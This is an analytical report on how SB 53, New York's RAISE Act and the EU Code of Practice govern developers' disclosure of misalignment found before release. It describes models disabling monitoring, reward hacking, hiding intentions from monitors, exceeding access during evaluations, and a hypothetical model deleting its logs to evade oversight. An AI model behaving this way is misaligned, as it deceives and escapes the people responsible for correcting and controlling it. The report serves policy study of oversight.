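# Mandatory Transparency Rules for Frontier AI and What Developers Do About Misalignment Found Before Release

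## The three rules and the findings they might reach

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers train them on very broad data, and the models can write text and software, work through technical problems and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Until recently, these companies largely decided for themselves how much to tell outsiders about the dangers they found in their models. Three sets of rules have changed that: California's SB 53 statute, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. All three call for the developers they cover to provide safety information, some of it publicly and some in confidential filings to a government office.

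### Misbehaviour found before release

A model is misaligned when it deceives, evades oversight, exceeds its permissions or otherwise acts against its developer's intentions. A pre-release misalignment finding is evidence of such behavior that the developer has before it offers the model to the public. A test showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen is a different kind of result, because the model is doing what its user asks and the danger comes from the user.

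*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, gives two examples. In the first, testers led o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, to believe that someone was monitoring its actions and that it would be shut down for acting on its goal. In 5% of cases, o1 tried to switch the monitoring off. In the second, OpenAI's researchers caught reasoning models in elaborate reward hacking during training. The models exploited flaws in how a task was scored to collect the reward without doing the task. The researchers also found that if developers monitor a model's written reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions. An obvious fix can therefore remove the visible sign and leave the behaviour in place, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers simply to fix what they find.

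Bommasani and colleagues thought none of their cases was likely to show an immediate risk, and the o1 test was a staged scenario. Findings like these are mostly early signs, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about how much the findings matter.

Misalignment found before release turns up in four places. During training, engineers may notice a model gaming its tasks. In evaluation, the developer's own staff set up situations designed to draw out bad behaviour. Outside testers with early access do similar work, though the value of their results depends on the time, depth of access and freedom to publish that the developer allows them. Companies also use new models internally before the public can, often for programming, and a model may misbehave during this ordinary work. Evaluations can affect real systems too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face,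 a company that hosts AI models.

Formal testing also provides weaker evidence than it used to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release, and they would have no finding to report under any reporting rule.

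### Disclosure before the rules

Developers disclosed such findings mainly in system cards, and still do. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The o1 result became public because OpenAI included it in one, though no law required this at the time.

The system cards followed from company safety policies, in which developers promised in advance what they would test and disclose. Anthropic, for instance, promised to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", leaving out sensitive details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such policies, gave Anthropic 90% for its commitments on sharing evaluation results but only 50% on replication, because the policy did not require a third party to reproduce them. These grades were for promises, so a high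 mark does not prove that a company kept them. The practice had spread by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated a safety framework that year, though most risk management remained voluntary.

In practice, developers often disclosed little, and the amount varied by subject. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures taken against them. Because the index measures only openness, a developer with a low score may have run careful tests without disclosing them, and outsiders had no way to tell.

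California's legislators based their case on that unevenness. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardized and objective. New York's legislature later adopted almost the same sentence. California's legislature did not accuse any developer in its findings of concealing a dangerous result or releasing a model it knew to be unsafe.

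The California Report made the fuller argument under the phrase "trust but verify". The people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it, so policy should use their expertise. They also have a commercial interest in what they say about it, so somebody else should be able to check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms while governments were deciding how to respond. Bommasani and colleagues added that they did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. For verification, they looked to outside evaluators and legal protection for whistleblowers.

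They also expected disclosure to change behaviour. If every company must publish its safety measures and others can verify them, people will notice when a company falls behind, which should lead to a "race to the top". They also raised the worry that publication could become a substitute for improvement, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They replied that journalists, academics and civil society groups can use public information to press for change, provided that governments plan how they will act on it. That expectation is reasonable, but in 2025 it was supported only by analogy with other industries, and nobody had yet observed frontier AI developers under a mandatory rule.

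### Who must report, to whom and since when

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put their number at about five to eight. Developers must publish some of the required information on their websites, and a system card can serve as the required transparency report. They send the rest, including reports of critical safety incidents, to the California Governor's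 Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the public has no right to see it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it covers models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so it can apply to developers headquartered in California. Developers will publish on their websites, as in California, and file confidential reports with DIGIT, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), adds independent audits.

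The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers may sign the Code, finished in July 2025, to show how they meet those duties. The Code's central filing is the Model Report, in which a signatory justifies its decision to release a model. The report is confidential and goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

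### How two bills about safeguards became laws about disclosure

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much more demanding. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown before they began training a covered model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also lists annual independent audits and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

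Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He said it might burden harmless uses, miss dangerous small models and "give the public a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wanted rules based on evidence, and asked three academic leaders for what became the California Report, published in June 2025. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law still selected models by computing power, the feature he had criticised, but it dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the compulsory audits.

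New York followed a similar path in less time. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with a text that closely tracks California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They removed the ban on deploying dangerous models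 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

So in both states, the governor rejected a bill or had it rewritten when it would have required developers to take certain safety measures or withhold certain models. Each governor then signed a bill that mostly covers what developers must disclose.

### Reporting a finding and acting on it

A duty to report requires a developer to disclose a finding to the public or to an agency, while a duty to act requires the developer to respond to the finding by fixing the model, delaying its release or withholding it.

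A developer might learn two weeks before a launch that its new model sometimes disables monitoring, as o1 did in testing. If the law imposes only a duty to report, the developer can describe the result accurately in its system card and launch on schedule. Under a law with only a duty to act, it may have to retrain the model, restrict it or delay the launch, but would never have to tell anyone why.

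The state laws mostly require reporting, but they can also oblige a developer to act on what it finds. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and in California a breach can cost up to $1 million. A company whose framework promises to hold back a model after a certain finding therefore has a legal duty to do so. But the company chooses what to promise, so a vague framework creates only a vague duty, and a framework that covers only weapons and cyberattacks may create none at all for a model that deceives its developer. California's legislators seem to have known how much they were leaving to developers. They said they intended to create more transparency, and added that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

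The three rules raise two separate questions. The first is whether they change what a developer must disclose when it finds its own model misbehaving. The second is whether having to disclose such a finding makes the developer more likely to fix the problem, delay the release or withhold the model.

The legal texts answer much of the first question, especially when compared with real findings from 2026 and the safety documents that companies published before and after the rules applied. The second is much harder because it is about cause. OpenAI disclosed the o1 result when no statute required it, so a similar paragraph in a 2026 system card is weak evidence that SB 53 led to the disclosure. Delays are no easier to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological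 weapons. Those decisions came before SB 53 applied, so developers sometimes act on a worrying result without a state reporting duty. Any effect of the rules has to be measured against that baseline. Release decisions and the enforcement record provide direct evidence about any such effect, while economic theory and the experience of industries with older reporting duties, such as aviation and medicine, provide indirect evidence.

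There is little direct evidence so far. By early December 2026, SB 53 had applied for eleven months and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four, while the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. There are very few large developers, and because most of them fall under more than one of the rules, there is no obvious comparison group. Much of what they file is secret. Cal OES will not begin its annual anonymized, aggregated summaries of incident reports until 2027, and New York's office will follow in 2028.

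The models also changed over the same months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed became documented incidents within a year, including models that gained unauthorized access to external databases. A developer that grew more cautious in 2026 may have been responding to those incidents, to the law or to both, and comparing 2025 with 2026 cannot separate the two causes. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so he is assessing an approach he helped design. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 chiefly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and by that standard the law could succeed in its first years without changing any release decision.

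## What California and New York require a developer to report

SB 53 has no general requirement to report misalignment. A developer that finds its model deceiving it or evading its controls must disclose this only if the finding meets the conditions for one of four reporting channels. The table outlines these channels, based on AGORA's copy of the statute.

| Channel | Who owes it | Where it goes | When |
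|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The developer's website | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | The developer's website | Before or at deployment |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
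| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

It helps to follow one invented case through all four. A large frontier developer lets its engineers use a new model for programming a month before the planned release. The engineers notice the model has been deleting entries from its activity log. Because those entries were missing, the company's monitoring software failed to flag commands the model had no permission to run. The episode caused no injury or damage, and the company thinks it can train the behaviour away. The company has clearly found misalignment before release, but whether it has to tell anyone depends largely on how it classifies the finding.

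### The threshold of catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern only "catastrophic risk", which the legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things:

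- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers misalignment through the item on evading control, and the words "development" and "use" mean that a catastrophic risk can exist before release. The size requirement, however, excludes much of this misalignment. The model in the example has evaded its developer's control, but the company has found a catastrophic risk only if such a model could foreseeably contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one event. One safety team might think it could, because a model that hides its commands today could hide a serious cyberattack later. Another might think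 that a coding assistant deleting log lines is a nuisance that more training will fix. Both views are plausible, and the statute leaves the initial judgment to the developer.

The legislature also excluded some harms. Dangerous information does not count if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

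### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. Several are administrative: how the company uses national and international standards, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), governs itself internally and keeps the framework up to date. The company must also explain how it handles risk, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and uses third parties to assess both the risks and the mitigations. It must describe how it reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

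The last item on the list is the closest to misalignment. The company must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The log-deleting model is close to a textbook example. The item on thresholds fits it less well because that item covers capabilities, whereas a misalignment finding usually concerns what a model tends to do. A company could set a threshold for a model's ability to evade monitoring, but the text doesn't require one for its tendency to do so.

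However, the framework does not have to include any findings. A company writes it in advance to describe its procedures, and can leave it unchanged whatever it finds in testing. The statute sets no minimum standard for what those procedures must achieve, so a developer can meet the requirement to describe its approach by honestly describing a lenient one. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists how detailed frameworks should be among the design choices California faces as it starts to implement the law.

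A finding can still lead indirectly to a change in the framework. If the company learns that its model has crossed a threshold in the framework and decides to move the threshold, it has probably made a material modification, and it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Readers would then see the change, but the company does not have to name the finding behind it, and it could launch the model before the 30 days are up. The text does not make clear which version binds the company in the meantime.

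### The transparency report

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to include test results in its transparency report, where the public might expect to read about a misbehaving model. The report has seven required items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

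A large frontier developer must also summarise in its report the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. It therefore has to include any misalignment finding that is among the results of such an assessment. For example, if the company covers evasion of monitoring in its catastrophic-risk assessments and the log deletions came up there, it has to summarise them. If the engineers recorded the deletions as a software fault and nobody included them in the assessment, the company can leave them out of this part of the report. A company that studies deception in a separate programme, outside its framework, can leave out those findings too.

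The summaries can be short. The legislature did not require figures, failure rates or test conditions, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match industry best practice. The company has to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but this requirement does not cover their conclusions. If an outside laboratory discovers that the model tampers with logs, the company has to report the discovery only if the laboratory's work formed part of the company's assessment under the framework.

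A company owes a report only if it deploys the model, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Sharing the model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so outside testers can examine it for months before a report is due. Selling access to a few customers appears to count, because the definition sets no minimum number of users. After an update, the company owes a new report only if it has "substantially modified" the model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides that.

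The company is allowed to publish the report on launch day, so outsiders may have no chance to react to a finding before customers have the model.

### The summary of risks from internal use

A company can use a model extensively in-house without deploying it in the statutory sense. California requires large frontier developers to regularly send Cal OES, through a confidential channel, a summary of "any assessment" they have made of the catastrophic risk from their in-house use of frontier models. The agency's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers one secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

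This is the most promising of the four channels for the log-deleting model, because the behaviour arose in internal use, the model got around the company's oversight, and the company's framework has to cover that subject. But the duty is to send a summary of "any" assessment of the risk, so if the company made no assessment, it has nothing to send. Its framework may commit it to making one, in which case failing to do so would breach the separate duty to comply with the framework.

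The scope of this channel is also unclear, because the legislature did not define "internal use". A model that writes code for the company's engineers is in internal use on any reading, but a model in training or under evaluation is a harder case. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a company could argue that training and testing are development and that their results do not belong in the summary. The opposing argument is that a company uses a model whenever it runs it on its own machines, whatever the purpose. Many misalignment findings come from training and evaluation, so the answer could determine whether the summary has to include them.

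Another weakness is that a finding from the first week of a quarter may not reach the state until three months later, when the model could already be on sale. The company can also choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies Cal OES in writing.

The statute gives Cal OES very little to do with the internal-use summaries it receives. The agency must review developers' incident reports, may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and must compile aggregated information about them each year, but none of those provisions mentions the summaries. For the summaries, the statute expressly requires only that the agency limit access to staff with a specific need to know and guard against unauthorised access. A careful official who read about the log deletions might well call the company, but the statute does not require it.

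### The critical safety incident report

The incident report is the only channel that an event can open by itself, without a launch or a scheduled filing. The legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
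- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

The incident categories for weight theft, realised catastrophe and loss of control all require harm that has already happened. A model that escapes its developer's control but only copies data or disrupts a company's servers does not meet the loss-of-control definition, because nobody has died or been injured. This requirement excludes nearly every pre-release finding, since developers look for problems early to catch them before they cause harm. The whistleblower section of SB 53 defines weight theft more broadly and also counts damage to property. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not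 cover the OpenAI hack.

The deception category does not require an injury, so misalignment findings fit most naturally there. A finding must satisfy all four of the category's elements.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", a phrase the legislature did not define. Deleting log entries so that a monitor misses forbidden commands would seem to qualify. Switching off a monitor in plain view may not, because it is defiance more than deception. A model that misleads customers, an outside website or another company's security team has not thereby deceived its developer. The model must also be a frontier model, one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The duty therefore does not cover a smaller research model that behaves in the same way or, on a literal reading, an early version of a large model that has not yet passed the threshold in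 training. The legislature encouraged developers to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models, but did not require it.

The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's own "controls or monitoring". A model that lies about having finished a task has deceived its developer, but it has not obviously subverted a control. Reward hacking is more debatable. The scoring of tasks in training could count as a control, though the phrase more naturally refers to safeguards that restrict and monitor a model. The words "to subvert" also seem to require a purpose, which researchers find hard to establish in models. The company in the example might claim that its model had picked up a habit of tidying files and deleted the log entries by accident. That would be hard to believe if the deletions came only after forbidden commands, but the company holds the records that would show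 whether they did.

For findings made before release, the most important element is that the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The o1 test, in which testers led the model to expect a shutdown and it sometimes tried to disable its monitoring, looks like such an evaluation, so its result would not have been a critical safety incident had SB 53 applied at the time, however often o1 tried. The exclusion is sensible in one respect. Without it, the companies that test hardest for deception might file the most incident reports, and Cal OES would have to separate spontaneous cases from staged ones.

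The exclusion does not cover all testing. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its programming or hacking skill, the exclusion does not obviously apply, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. It also does not cover misbehaviour in training or in ordinary internal work, which includes the example. A developer might reply that it designed a broad set of tests to elicit every kind of bad behaviour. The text gives no way to decide how specific the design has to be.

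Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars apply here too. The log-deleting model meets the other elements fairly comfortably, so whether the company must report it probably depends on this one. "Demonstrates" is a strict standard, and a worrying hint may not meet it. "Increased" requires a baseline, but the statute doesn't specify one. The company could compare the new model with its previous one, or compare its risk estimates from before and after the discovery.

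A developer that corrects the behaviour within a day may claim that the risk never rose materially. A critic would answer that a model that has learned to hide from its monitor has weakened the company's defence against every other danger the monitor was meant to catch. The critic has the better argument when the model is capable and has wide access to company systems. But the developer first decides whether the episode qualifies, and if it decides against reporting, Cal OES may never hear of it.

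A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The legislature did not specify whether the 15 days start when engineers first see the behaviour or when the company concludes that it meets the definition.

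The report can be brief, covering the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer does not have to give a cause, a remedy or its plans for release, and filing the report does not suspend a launch. The duty applies to every frontier developer, though only large ones face a civil penalty for ignoring it.

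### Tests, redactions and shelved models

A company uses all four channels to report information it already has. The statute does not require any particular test, whether for deception, evasion of oversight or anything else, beyond those the company has promised in its framework. After the July hack, OpenAI called for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for some serious incidents during training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

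Companies may also redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redactions about misalignment would be proper, because a precise account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone else get past it. But the company makes the first judgment of what is necessary, and the statute does not require it to file the unredacted text with any agency, so readers cannot easily tell whether a redaction was necessary. The permission covers only published documents and does not mention the confidential filings to Cal OES.

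A developer need not publicly disclose anything about a model it never deploys. If the log deletions alarm the company enough that it shelves the model, it owes no transparency report. The internal-use summary and the incident report may still apply, but both are confidential. The law therefore requires the least public disclosure in the cases where a finding did most to change a release decision, which makes it harder for outsiders to study how findings affect decisions.

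### False and misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone is not enough.

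As worded, the rule extends beyond the required documents and covers a blog post or an interview as well as a system card. But an untrue claim that a model is honest with customers, or that it never games its tests, breaks the rule only if the claim relates to catastrophic risk or the company's framework.

The rule is also much weaker against omissions than against false statements. New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have banned knowing "omissions" from a developer's safety documents as well as false statements in them. SB 53's rule does not mention omissions. If the company in the example writes in its system card that it found no sign of the model evading oversight, the sentence is false, and anyone who knew about the deletions would struggle to claim good faith. If the card does not discuss evasion, a court has no statement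 on the subject to examine.

Half-truths fall in between. The company might report that its model passed every staged test of evasion but leave out what the model did when the engineers used it. Such a report could mislead even if every sentence in it were accurate. The rule may be most useful for misalignment findings in cases like this. It does not require a company to discuss evasion, but a company that does takes a legal risk if it publishes reassurance that its own records contradict.

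### Where New York differs

New York's legislators copied California's four channels, its definition of a critical safety incident and its false-statement rule almost word for word into the amended act published by the New York State Senate, and they kept the deception category unchanged. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the duties on frameworks and transparency reports as identical, which is very nearly right. California requires developers to describe in a framework how they approach the ten subjects, but New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Once the act takes effect, a regulator could cite those words against a vague framework.

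New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's legislators specified that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. The second trigger keeps a company from delaying the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. It does not widen the definition of an incident, though, so a finding that fails one element of the deception category in California also fails it in New York.

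Developers will send their reports to DIGIT, which has somewhat more control over internal-use summaries than Cal OES does. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use an alternative to quarterly filing, and each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter under current guidance from the Department of Financial Services, according to a compliance guide in the National Law Review. DIGIT may also share these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies.

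Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and three points of contact, but no information about how a model behaves.

The office's power to make rules could matter much more. It may adopt regulations needed to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. It could plausibly use this power to define internal use or to require more information about misalignment findings. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California gave its agency no comparable authority. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027, but these include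 only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the four incident categories and the ten framework subjects and sets a 72-hour deadline. The enacted law has substantially the same core requirements as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it does not require developers to publish frameworks until January 2028.

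### The release ban that New York dropped

New York's original bill would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the model's conduct also had to be something that, if done by a person, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for uses such as training and evaluation. In the example, the ban could have applied to the engineers' programming work as well as to the launch.

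The bill's other duties were stronger too. Before deployment, a developer had to put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An incident could qualify without the model deceiving anyone, and the bill had no exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so the log deletions would have been much more likely to qualify.

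Under that bill, the company would have had to decide whether releasing the log-deleting model created an unreasonable risk, and to withhold it if so. Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity had some merit here, because engineers cannot easily predict what a court will find unreasonable. A company might have withheld a harmless model to be safe, or persuaded itself that a dangerous one was fine. Still, the test concerned the model itself, and the amended act has no equivalent. A large developer may deploy a model with a serious misalignment finding if it publishes the required documents, files any report that is due, avoids misleading statements and keeps to its own framework. The act does still forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York if the developer has no current disclosure statement on file or has not paid its share of the office's costs.

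## What the EU Code of Practice requires

Unlike either state law, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. The company must also report serious incidents. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. Article 53 adds documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models more widely.

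Article 55 is short and contains little guidance on what a company should do after catching its model deleting its own activity log. The Code of Practice provides the detail for companies that choose to sign it.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and contains everything in the Code about misalignment. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

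The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories mainly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking that signatories keep to the Code and will give them "increased trust".

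A company that declines to sign must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but the Act still applies to it. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has not automatically broken the law, because the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act. The company would be in an awkward position, however, if it had departed from the document it was using to prove its compliance.

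The Commission listed 21 signatories as of 9 September 2026. The best-known developers of large models among them are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. A company that has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter, and the list does not show which of the smaller companies signed it.

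xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code on 18 July 2025, as UGGC Avocats' *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication Of The First General-purpose AI* recounts. A year later Meta did agree to sign an EU code, which Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced, but that one deals with labelling AI-generated content and has no bearing on misalignment.

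### Loss of control as a named risk

Suppose the company with the log-deleting model has signed the Code and plans to launch in Europe. The Code has no equivalent of California's casualty and damage thresholds. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must identify four specified systemic risks for its model, and one of the four is loss of control. (The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.)

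Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment with human intent, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. A company can argue that the risk is small, but it can't skip the assessment by arguing that nobody could plausibly die.

The Code also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. It calls these tendencies propensities, and its list of them in Appendix 1.3.2 reads much like a list of misalignment findings. The list includes misalignment with human intent, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways such as deception, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion with other AI models. Signatories must consider these propensities as potential sources of systemic risk. The ability to evade human oversight is on a separate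 list of capabilities, so the log deletions are relevant to both lists.

The Code's definition of deception is much wider than California's reporting category. It covers behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in anyone, including customers and outside companies, and gives the example of a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. The word "systematically" might exclude a single odd episode. The definition does not exclude behaviour in tests designed to elicit it, so o1's attempts to switch off its monitoring would be relevant. Unlike California's category, the Code's definition is used for assessment, and deception does not by itself trigger a report.

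### What the company must test

Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a good deal of testing. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, using methods that are at least state of the art. Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators might find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Measure 1.2 adds lighter checks at chosen points throughout development, so a signatory should be examining a model well before the full assessment required ahead of launch.

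The Code accounts for the possibility that a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Appendix 3.2 requires methods that minimise the risk of deception during an evaluation. Appendix 3.4 requires that the evaluation team have adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations. However, a signatory can follow the Code fully and still miss behaviour that a model hides if no available technique reliably exposes it.

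The company must then work out how the behaviour might lead to harm. For the log-deleting model, the company might describe a scenario in which a later version conceals a cyberattack from the monitor. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm, but the estimate can be qualitative, such as a rating of "moderate".

Appendix 3.5 also requires testing by outside evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no known difference in its propensities that could materially raise the risk. The log-deleting model would be unlikely to meet that last condition if its predecessor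 did not delete logs. The second exception is for a company that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

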